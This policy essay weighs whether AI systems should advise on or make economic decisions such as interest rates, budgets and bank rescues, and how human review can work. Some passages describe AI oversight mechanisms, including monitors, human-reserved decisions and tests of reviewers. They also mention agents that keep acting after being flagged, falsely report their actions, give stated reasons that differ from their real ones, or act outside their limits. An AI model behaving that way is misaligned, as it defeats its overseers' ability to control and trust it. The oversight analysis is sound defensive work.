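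### Who chooses the aims?

Competence is no help with the argument from values, because somebody has to state the aims first. The weight on unemployment in the loss formula is one example. Another is how much to care about the future. Suppose a flood barrier costs 30 today and will prevent damage of 100 in 50 years. To compare the two figures, economists shrink the later one by a fixed percentage for each year, called the discount rate:

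100 / 1.01⁵⁰ = 61

100 / 1.04⁵⁰ = 14

The barrier is well worth building at a discount rate of 1 percent but a waste of money at 4 percent. Part of the rate reflects a forecast that people will be richer in 50 years and so will need the money less. The rest reflects how much a government should care about people who are not yet born, and a better forecaster has no special insight into that.

Elected people could set the aims and let a machine choose the means. Britain already divides decisions this way between people, with the government setting the 2 percent inflation target and the Bank of England choosing the interest rate. This works because the aim is easy to measure and the Bank has only a few tools. But even here the line between aims and means is blurred, because the target does not specify how quickly the Bank should bring inflation down after a shock, and doing so faster normally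 means more job losses.

The line is harder to draw for budgets, because equally effective means can affect people very differently. Suppose a country with ten regions of equal size has two ways to make the same budget saving. Both would raise national unemployment to half a percentage point above its lowest sustainable level. One trims spending everywhere, while the other closes the shipyards that employ much of a single region. The table shows the loss from unemployment, measured as the squared gap from that lowest level, first for the national rate and then as the average of the regional losses.

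| Budget cut | Extra unemployment | Loss from the national figure | Average regional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.5 points in every region | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concentrated | 5 points in one region, none elsewhere | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A machine using only the national formula would score the two equally, while one using the regional formula would score the shipyard closures as ten times as bad. The legislature could specify the regional formula, but the same problem would arise with age groups, industries or families with children. Nobody can list every such comparison in advance, and whoever makes the unlisted ones is choosing aims as well as means.

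The division may fail completely in a crisis, when officials may have to set their own aims. People also find out what they care about by seeing the options. A parliament that has promised never to rescue a bank may change its mind when it learns that a failing bank processes the wages of a million workers.

However, these points also count against unelected human officials. Congress has not told the Fed how much weight to give unemployment, so the twelve committee members each choose their own, and they are wealthier and better educated than most of the people who could lose their jobs. Estlund's doubts about economists' moral vision apply directly to them. The argument from values therefore supports giving more of the choice to elected representatives or citizens, but it gives little reason to prefer a committee of experts to a machine.

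AI might help citizens make the choice. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system that interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue and shows others what they said, next to a prediction of how much support a policy would have. In an experiment with 181 people who all faced decisions that went against their preferences, those who used the display found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. The experiment was small, and it tested a tool that informed people rather than one that decided for them.

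People can check how much values matter in a particular case. In the interest-rate example from the start, a rise is better than holding for anyone whose weight on unemployment is below 3. If every member of a parliament had a weight between 0.5 and 2, they would all agree on the rise, and only an error in the forecast could make it the wrong choice. Accuracy would then matter far more than who decides. If their weights ranged from 1 to 6, no improvement in forecasting could settle the question, and letting a machine choose would favour some members' values over others'.

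### What the public accepts

Surveys show wide support for AI as an assistant and little support for AI as a decision-maker. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Although 72 percent had used a major AI tool, fewer than one in ten would let AI make an unsupervised final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About half thought AI should have no part in such decisions. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US citizens in spring 2026 and found that 23 percent had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 32 percent trusted it to make unbiased ones.

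These answers could reflect doubts about AI's competence as much as a belief in human authority. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, separated the two by asking people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8 percent said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. These respondents seem to reject AI decisions however large the gap in competence. But they were not told how much more accurate the AI would be, and some may not have believed the assumption. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries through an online recruitment service, and two-thirds were under 35.

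The same survey suggests that people dislike delegation in general. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7 percent of respondents chose an AI that decides for them and 8.4 percent chose a human who does so. Half wanted to decide for themselves after an AI helped them understand the issues. If these preferences determined who should hold power, they would count against central banks almost as much as against AI.

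Other questions produce very different results. In December 2025, Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reported that 41 percent of likely US voters under 40 would support giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy, with 49 percent opposed. The question, printed in The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve" and referred to taking power away from "most human lawmakers". The Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group that co-sponsored the poll, explained the result by saying that young voters think the current system is failing them. Many of those in favor may have been expressing dissatisfaction with Congress more than support for AI.

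People's views also depend on what they compare AI with. In an experiment in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, respondents who first had to think about human bias found AI decisions less problematic. Experiencing an actual decision can make people less favourable to AI. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, let participants in a laboratory choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. More than 60 percent chose the algorithm, but they were then less satisfied with its decisions than with people's. This is the closest of these studies to economic policy, although redistributing money among a few participants is very different from setting a national budget.

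People are more accepting of AI when it advises and humans decide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported human decision-makers. Many people doubt that governments will keep humans in charge. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 37 percent of people across its member countries were confident that humans would have the final say in critical areas, and 36 percent were not. People were also more confident that AI would improve services (43 percent) than that it would treat everyone fairly (35 percent).

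Popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an authority to be legitimate. But in monetary policy, public distrust can make the decision-maker less competent. Eickmeier and Petersen (2025) cite research showing that trust in a central bank helps keep people's inflation expectations close to its target. Human central bankers cannot take that trust for granted either. The share of people in the euro area who trust the European Central Bank was once above 60 percent, fell to 30 percent in the mid-2010s and has since recovered to about 50 percent.

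The earlier relationship between inflation and unemployment gives an idea of what distrust could cost. Suppose an AI system has a target of 2 percent, but people do not believe in it and expect 4 percent. If the system brings inflation down to 2 percent anyway, unemployment is:

u = u* − 0.5(2 − 4) = u* + 1

In the country with 30 million workers, that means 300,000 jobs lost for as long as people expect 4 percent inflation. If the system's better judgement would otherwise save 30,000 jobs, the losses would at first be ten times that number. They would shrink as people saw that inflation stayed low, and there would be none if people trusted the system from the start.

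## Does giving people the final say improve decisions?

Supporters of giving people the final say hope to combine an AI system's accuracy with human judgement. Success depends mainly on how well people can tell when the system is wrong, and experiments suggest that they are often bad at this.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer really has the final say only if they can understand, question and reject a proposal. If an AI system recommends a higher interest rate, a committee member needs to know which aims and data it used and how often its past recommendations were wrong. She must be able to ask what it would recommend if oil prices fell, and get the answer before the vote. She also needs a workable alternative and permission to choose it without first proving that the system is wrong.

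Careful review takes time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. They warn that such volumes push reviewers towards approving work they have not properly checked. An interest-rate committee that meets eight times a year can avoid this problem, but a tax authority that assesses thousands of returns a day, or officials who have an hour to stop a bank run, may not.

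Even a careful reviewer can make decisions worse. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right a share *a* of the time. The reviewer overrules a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones:

final accuracy = a − a × r + (1 − a) × w

The reviewer improves accuracy only if w / r is greater than a / (1 − a), where w is the chance that she overrules a wrong answer, r is the chance that she overrules a right one, and a is the share of answers the system gets right. This becomes harder as systems improve. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95 percent of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely.

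### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The table shows average effects as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A negative number means the combination did worse than the party named in the second column.

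| Results included | Compared with | Average effect of combining |
|---|---|---|
| All | Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | Whichever was better alone | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | Whichever was better alone | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People were better than AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| AI was better than people | AI alone | −0.54 |
| All | People alone | +0.64 |

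On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is demanding, because an institution does not always know in advance which will do better. A government determined to keep people in charge should care more about the gain of 0.64 over people alone. That figure is probably too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped people.

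In one experiment in the review, giving people the final say lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, compared with using the AI alone. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, 4 points below the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes that the AI made in every 100 photographs.

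Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, giving people the final say helps least when the AI is more competent than they are, which is the case that matters here. Showing people the AI's reasons or confidence made no significant difference on average.

The effects varied widely between experiments, nearly all of which predate today's language models. Many participants were students or people recruited online, who are a poor stand-in for a committee with expert staff and weeks to prepare.

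### Thirty start-ups

A newer study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), compared how well people and language models from 2025 predicted which of 30 American technology start-ups would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays towards new products. People and models made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still under way, so no model could have learned the results in training. Both groups read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the start-ups' names and how much they had raised so far.

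Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 start-ups in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the start-ups by number of wins. Together, 346 managers covered the same 870 comparisons, with each manager making three. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 start-ups on paper, on camera and without AI.

In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance.

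| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Best model and best investor, averaged | 0.67 | Not given |

Averaging the best investor's ranking equally with the best model's produced a less accurate ranking than the model's alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap" and warn that a human final check can make a better model's results worse. But the study didn't give anyone the final say, since the investor never saw the model's ranking or chose where to depart from it.

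Averaging did harm because it gave the investor's view too much weight. The figures also imply that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58, so the best possible mixture would have given the investor's view a weight of only about 4 percent. A reviewer with information that the model lacked would deserve more weight, as in the earlier interest-rate example.

The best model's lead over the best investor is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.063). The researchers picked that model out of 19 after seeing the results, so part of its score is probably luck. In a second round with 26 other projects and no human forecasters, the models were slightly less accurate and their ranking changed somewhat.

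The ranking of people and models changes again when the aim is to pick a few big winners. The managers' five favourites raised 85 percent as much as the actual top five, about the same as the better models' choices. The best investor's five raised only 50 percent. This measure would matter more to a public fund that invests in start-ups, because most of the money went to a handful of projects. By that standard, the study gives a good reason to doubt individual experts, but a much weaker reason to prefer AI to a large group of people.

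### Accepting too much and changing too much

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it. Medindia's *Overtrusting AI* describes an experiment in which participants controlled a simulated armed drone and had to tell enemies from allies after seeing each photograph for less than a second. A robot then gave them random advice. Participants knew that it might be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first choices to about 50 percent on their final ones.

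A reviewer may also become more confident while becoming less accurate. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports on five experiments, published in July 2026, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. When researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI and confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Professionals are susceptible too. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic trial in which researchers randomly told analysts' AI agents which of two reasonable options to favour. The 50 analysts chose that option in 86 percent of decisions.

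Researchers in these experiments deliberately made the advice wrong, random or one-sided. The results show that people are poor at resisting bad advice, but they don't show how often a good system would give bad advice.

People don't always defer, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. But generosity is a question of values, and people may hold on to their values more firmly than to their estimates. If committee members behave the same way, they might accept an AI system's inflation forecast too easily while keeping their own view of how much unemployment matters.

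People who know a subject seem to be somewhat less swayed by AI advice about it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI advice on investment choices. The 152 participants with less investment experience moved further towards the AI's view than the 88 with more. Participants rated their own experience, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The result still suggests that a minister who knows little about banking is a weaker check on an AI system than a bank supervisor.

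The opposite mistake is over-correction, in which people overrule the machine when it is right. Warning reviewers to be more sceptical can reduce over-reliance but increase over-correction. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who made both mistakes. They often overrode an AI tool's confident predictions, and often replaced their own better predictions with the tool's when it was uncertain. The tool did not explain its predictions well enough for them to tell when to rely on it and when to rely on their own judgement.

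### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can also get worse with time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when a machine handles the routine work, its human operator is left with the rare, difficult cases and loses the practice that would have helped with them.

A Polish study suggests that even experienced doctors who remain in charge can lose skill after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. Before the change, doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4 percent of the examinations they still did without AI. The study was observational, so differences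 between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

Losing a skill does not always matter. Few economists can still do by hand the calculations that their computers do, and policy is no worse for it. But if a central bank relies on its staff to catch an AI's forecasting mistakes, they need to stay good at forecasting themselves. Unless they regularly forecast without the AI, they may gradually overrule fewer of its wrong answers. If so, *w* in the formula falls, just as improvements in the AI raise the standard that a useful reviewer has to meet.

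### Catching the rare disaster

Most of these experiments count all mistakes equally, so they may undervalue human review. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including people can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, if they prevent rare and very damaging errors.

The earlier example of delegation shows how large this benefit could be. There, a bias of 10 points in one decision out of 100 raised the AI system's expected loss to 1.36, compared with 1 for a committee deciding alone. Now suppose that the committee reviews the system's proposals. It meddles in ordinary decisions and raises their error variance from 0.36 to 0.52, but it spots four out of five of the disastrous proposals and makes its own choice instead. The expected loss is:

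0.99 × 0.52 + 0.01 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100.36) = 0.72

The committee's review is clearly worth having, even though it makes 99 decisions out of 100 worse. The committee needs to spot only about one disaster in six for the system with review to do better than the system alone, and just over half for it to do better than the committee alone.

Committee members would surely notice a proposal to set the interest rate 10 percentage points too high in a normal month. They might miss an equally harmful proposal in a banking crisis, when nobody knows what a sensible rate would be. Giving people the final say therefore helps most against errors that are large and obvious. It protects much less against a small bias that persists for years or a plausible mistake in an emergency.

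### Cover for a faulty system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that requiring it anyway lets agencies defend flawed systems by pointing out that a person makes the last decision. When such a system fails, the agency's leaders and the company that sold it can blame that person.

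Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have to approve. On his argument, a government should not use the promise of human review to excuse a system that it could not otherwise justify. This does not mean that review is useless, since even a poor check may catch some mistakes.

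Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little formal human authority can achieve. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. The scheme relied on a simple calculation, not AI. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records gave annual income. If a person did not supply details, the system often divided that income evenly across 26 fortnights.

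Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year makes it look as if she earned $500 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × $400 = $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all, even though she owes nothing.

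Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies themselves. The scheme left recipients to prove the system wrong, often with payslips several years old. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

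People had authority over the scheme at every level, but the powers a reviewer needs were split among different groups. Government lawyers understood the problem and warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but they could not stop it. The Cabinet could have stopped the scheme, but approved it on the understanding that it required no change in the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using it for everybody else. The government also expected the scheme to save a great deal of money, so the people with the power to reject it had a reason not to examine it too closely.

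Either a more accurate system or officials who listened to their lawyers would have avoided Robodebt's false debts, so the case is not an argument for handing such decisions to AI. It does show that human approval guarantees little unless someone with the power to reject a system also has the knowledge and motive to do so.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

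According to European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee approve everything. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract.

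Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits or credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to the conditions for a real final say, but Article 14 deals with automation bias mainly by requiring that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. In the drone experiment, knowing that the robot might be wrong did not help participants much.

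The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, a European Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, since it covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

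Neither article covers macroeconomic policy. The GDPR protects individuals against decisions about them, and an interest rate is not a decision about any particular person. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include setting interest rates, drawing up national budgets or rescuing banks. A central bank's founding law matters more. The European Central Bank's statute gives interest-rate decisions to its Governing Council, whose members must normally vote in person. The statute therefore guarantees them the final say over an AI system's advice, but it does not require that they be able to check that advice.

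## How could decisions be divided between people and AI?

A government could give people and AI systems different parts of the work, rather than requiring people to have the final say on every decision. The table compares four ways to do this, and a country could combine them.

| Division | What people do | What the AI system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | Set and rank the aims | Predicts what each option would achieve, or picks one | Aims and means are hard to separate |
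| By type of decision | Decide cases that are rare, disputed or hard to reverse | Decides routine cases | A routine case can become a crisis within hours |
| By legal conditions | Write the limits, check the reasons, renew the authority | Decides within the limits and gives reasons | A system can follow the procedure and still decide badly |
| By a reserved list | Authorise every decision on the list | Prepares those decisions and makes the others | People may approve without checking |

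### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known proposal for dividing decisions by subject in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Citizens would still elect representatives, who would write a formula for national welfare, which might combine output, health and leisure, and have it measured. Prediction markets, rather than the representatives, would then determine which policies to adopt.

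Each proposal would have two markets, both trading a contract whose payout depends on measured welfare some years later. Trades in the first market stand only if the proposal becomes law, and trades in the second stand only if it fails. Otherwise, the trades are cancelled and the traders get their money back. Suppose the contract pays one dollar for each point on a welfare index. If it trades at $62 in the first market and $60 in the second, traders expect the proposal to raise welfare by two points, and it becomes law.

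Hanson argues that a single vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study policy, whereas anyone who knows that a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. AI makes the idea more practical. Few people would trade on thousands of minor proposals, but an AI forecaster that costs a few dollars a question could estimate welfare with and without each one.

The main technical objection is that these prices are conditional forecasts, while a government needs causal ones. Suppose officials in the earlier example of rate cuts and recessions still made the decision themselves and used the markets as advice. Traders who could not see the state of the economy would expect more recessions after a cut, even though cutting lowers the risk. Officials who followed the prices would never cut, and recessions would occur in 15.2 percent of periods instead of 12.

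Hanson replies that the problem mostly disappears if the market price determines the decision at an announced time, because traders then don't have to guess at officials' hidden reasons. He has also suggested randomly rejecting a small share of the proposals that would otherwise pass, so that some rejections carry no information about the economy. A government might accept random rejection for road schemes, but not for a bank rescue.

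Other critics doubt that voters can settle their values in advance. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that values and beliefs are not easy to separate. Anything left out of the formula would carry no weight, and people could propose policies that exploited the omission. For example, if the formula ignored shortages, they could propose price controls.

Rich traders might also try to buy a policy by moving prices. Hanson argues that anyone who pushes a price away from the best estimate offers easy profits to better-informed traders. In a laboratory market he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), traders with a reason to push the price up did not make it less accurate. But the stakes there were small, whereas the owners of a failing bank would gladly lose millions in a market to win a rescue worth billions.

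MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, has used markets of this kind to choose among proposals since late 2023. It measures success by the price of its own token, a measure its investors already agree on. A country would have to agree on a formula for measuring success before the markets could open.

### Routine supervision, interest rates and bank rescues

Dividing decisions by type avoids needing one formula for all of them. Danielsson's range from routine tasks to crises depends mostly on how often a decision recurs and how clear its aims are. How easily people can reverse a decision and how much harm a mistake would do matter just as much.

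| | Routine bank supervision | Normal rate decision | Bank rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Thousands of checks a year | About eight a year | Perhaps once in a career |
| Reversibility | Usually easy | The rate is reversible, lost jobs are not | Very low |
| Clarity of aims | Detailed written rules | Stated aims without agreed weights | Officials may have to set the aims themselves |
| Harm from one mistake | Usually small | Moderate | Very large |
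| Sensible division | AI decides, staff recheck a sample and hear appeals | AI forecasts and recommends, the committee chooses | AI gathers facts and tests options, ministers choose |

How often a decision is made matters because frequent decisions let people measure how often a system is wrong. If a supervisor receives 20,000 reports from banks each year and an AI system wrongly clears 1 in 200, it makes 100 mistakes. Staff who recheck 400 reports at random can expect to find two of them, and will soon know roughly how bad the problem is. If an AI system set interest rates at eight meetings a year, the same error rate would produce one bad decision every 25 years on average.

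This division is weak because cases do not stay in their category. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, about a quarter of its deposits. Regulators closed it the next morning, and two days later the government guaranteed all of its deposits. Within days, a matter for routine supervision had become a bank rescue. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank but had been slow to make it fix them. A rule that sent any finding still open after six months to senior officials would have helped more than a system that was better at spotting problems.

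A supervisor could also let an AI system tighten oversight of a bank on its own, but not relax it. The system might demand more data or issue a warning, which only a person could withdraw. This limits the damage from a system that is too lenient. But even a cautious step can be risky, since delaying a bank's payments for an hour to investigate could start a run.

### Limits, reasons and expiry

Administrative law, from which Caputo takes his conditions for delegating to AI, has further lessons.

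One principle is that an agency should not have the last word on what its own powers mean. For forty years, US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 because, according to Caputo, it gave agencies too much autonomy. Suppose a law let an AI system make emergency loans to "solvent" banks, meaning banks with assets worth more than their debts. In a panic, nobody knows what the assets are worth, so a system that could interpret "solvent" for itself could lend to almost any bank.

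Caputo would also separate the technical work from the decision. In one of his examples, an AI system researches and proposes the level of risk at which an AI company must do a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. In another, a system allocates staff and money for safety tests, but a person must approve any very large shift. A bank supervisor could use the same arrangement to set how much of its own funds each bank must hold, letting the system make small changes and officials decide on large ones.

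Congress has imposed similar limits on the Fed. In 2010 it barred the Fed from using its emergency powers to rescue a single firm and required the Treasury secretary's approval for any emergency lending programme. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the response to the 2008 crisis, argued in *Firefighting* (2019) that such restrictions would make the next crisis harder to fight. Limits on an AI system would involve the same trade-off, because rules meant to stop reckless rescues can also block necessary ones.

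Taking power back is often harder than giving it away. Congress used to write laws that let one of its chambers cancel an agency's decision, but the Supreme Court struck down such provisions in 1983. Congress now normally needs to pass a new law, which the president can veto. An expiry date would avoid this problem for AI. If a system's authority ended every two years unless the legislature renewed it, the decision would return to people without a new law.

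These checks work less well if the system's stated reasons are not its real ones. Caputo also warns that administrative law does not fit every problem with AI.

### Decisions that only people may authorise

A list of decisions reserved for people is simpler to state. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed that AI companies disclose which decisions only people may authorise. They focus on decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong, such as approving a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of AI agents. They say it is unclear which decisions the companies reserve now. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for some decisions but has not named them.

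The proposal also includes ways to check whether the limits hold. Companies would insert flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit, and report what share of the flawed ones people rejected. US airport security already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Companies would also have to describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

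Pistillo and colleagues want outsiders to examine these reports because voluntary openness has had limits. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is the most extensive independent one so far, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

A central bank could reserve emergency loans, bank closures and interest-rate votes in the same way. In a rehearsal, its staff could give the committee a briefing based on last year's oil price and see whether anyone noticed. The proposed score counts only the bad proposals that people reject, so an official who rejected everything would get a perfect result. The test should also include sound proposals and count how many of those people reject, since needless overruling can cancel the benefit of catching mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who suspect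 a test behave differently, so the results probably look better than everyday practice.

Reserving a decision for people also takes time that a crisis may not allow. In one incident at OpenAI, automated monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept working for another two and a half hours. A bank facing a run could fail in that time.

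### A staged trial for a rate-setting committee

An ordinary interest-rate decision falls between routine decisions and emergencies, so it is a good case for testing whether AI should do more than advise. A trial could begin by giving an AI system the same briefing as the committee before each meeting. The system would recommend a rate and forecast inflation and unemployment under each option. The national audit office would keep the recommendation and forecasts secret for a year so that neither committee members nor investors could react to them.

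The legislature would set the weight on unemployment before the trial began, and the auditors would set the scoring rules. The auditors would also score simple alternatives, such as leaving the interest rate unchanged or following the Taylor rule. Because developers often replace their models, the auditors would record every change of version and keep the old version running alongside the new one.

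After at least three years, the committee could start opening the recommendations at its meetings. Members would vote, read the system's advice and vote again. Comparing the two votes would show how much the advice swayed them. If the system's forecasts had proved clearly better and it had stayed within its instructions, the legislature could then give it limited authority. For example, the committee might set the rate at every second meeting, and the system could move it by up to a quarter of a point at the meetings in between. A majority of the committee could reverse the move at any time, and the authority would expire after two years.

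The legislature should write the conditions for withdrawing the AI system's authority before anyone has a stake in the result. These might include two years of forecasts worse than the committee's, a false report by the system about its own actions, any action outside its limits, or the start of a banking crisis.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, offer a reason to act on a single incident. They model failures that come in clusters, because an agent may build on its own earlier mistake. In its simplest form, the model is:

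λ(t) = μ + α Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of incidents a month, μ is the normal rate, and the tᵢ are the dates of past incidents. Each incident raises the rate by α, and β determines how quickly the effect fades. If μ is 0.1, α is 0.3 and the effect halves every month, one incident raises the expected rate from 0.1 to 0.4 a month. Three months later the rate has fallen to about 0.14, and the committee might consider returning control to the system.

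Yan and colleagues tested the idea on records of AI agents at work. In one dataset, with 9,017 scored decisions and 270 failures, a model that took past failures into account predicted later ones better than a model that did not. In simulations, switching control back and forth between people and AI worked better than leaving either permanently in charge. Yan and colleagues call their analysis of the records exploratory, and none of this work concerns economic policy. A system that starts afresh at each meeting would not carry a mistake forward in its working memory, so an incident might instead reveal a permanent fault. Waiting three months would not fix such a fault, and the central bank would have to find the cause.

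The trial's main limitation is the small number of meetings. Suppose the committee's inflation forecasts typically miss by 0.6 points and the system's by 0.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The average gap between their squared errors is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. If the errors follow a bell curve, that gap typically varies by about 0.304 from one forecast to the next, so the number of forecasts needed to distinguish the system's lead from luck is roughly:

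(2 × 0.304 / 0.11)² ≈ 31

At four forecasts a year, that takes almost eight years. It would take longer in practice, because forecasts for overlapping periods tend to go wrong together. A system that typically missed by only 0.4 points would stand out after about three years.

The recommended rates are much harder to judge, because detecting the effect of a quarter-point difference takes about 144 decisions by the earlier estimate. If the system and the committee disagreed at two meetings a year, collecting that many would take 72 years. The legislature would therefore have to rely mainly on forecasts, simulations and the system's conduct.

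A sealed trial also cannot show how people would behave if they knew that a machine was setting the rate. Investors might run copies of the same model to predict its next decision, or try to influence the news it uses as input. And a trial held in calm years would provide almost no evidence of how the system would perform in a crisis.

### Albania's AI minister

Some organisations have given AI a formal position without first running a trial. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, although VITAL had no legal standing as a director.

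In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the contests in which firms bid for government contracts. He promised this would make tenders completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, but his government gave no details of how people would oversee the system. Diella had been helping citizens use a government website since January 2025, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025).

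A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The government had never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The case therefore provides no record of AI-awarded contracts to compare with those that officials award.

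The Diella case shows how much an AI system depends on the people who run it. Prosecutors allege that managers at the state agency that built and operates Diella rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. But even an incorruptible system can only compare the bids it receives against the requirements it is given, and a dishonest official can write those requirements to suit one firm.

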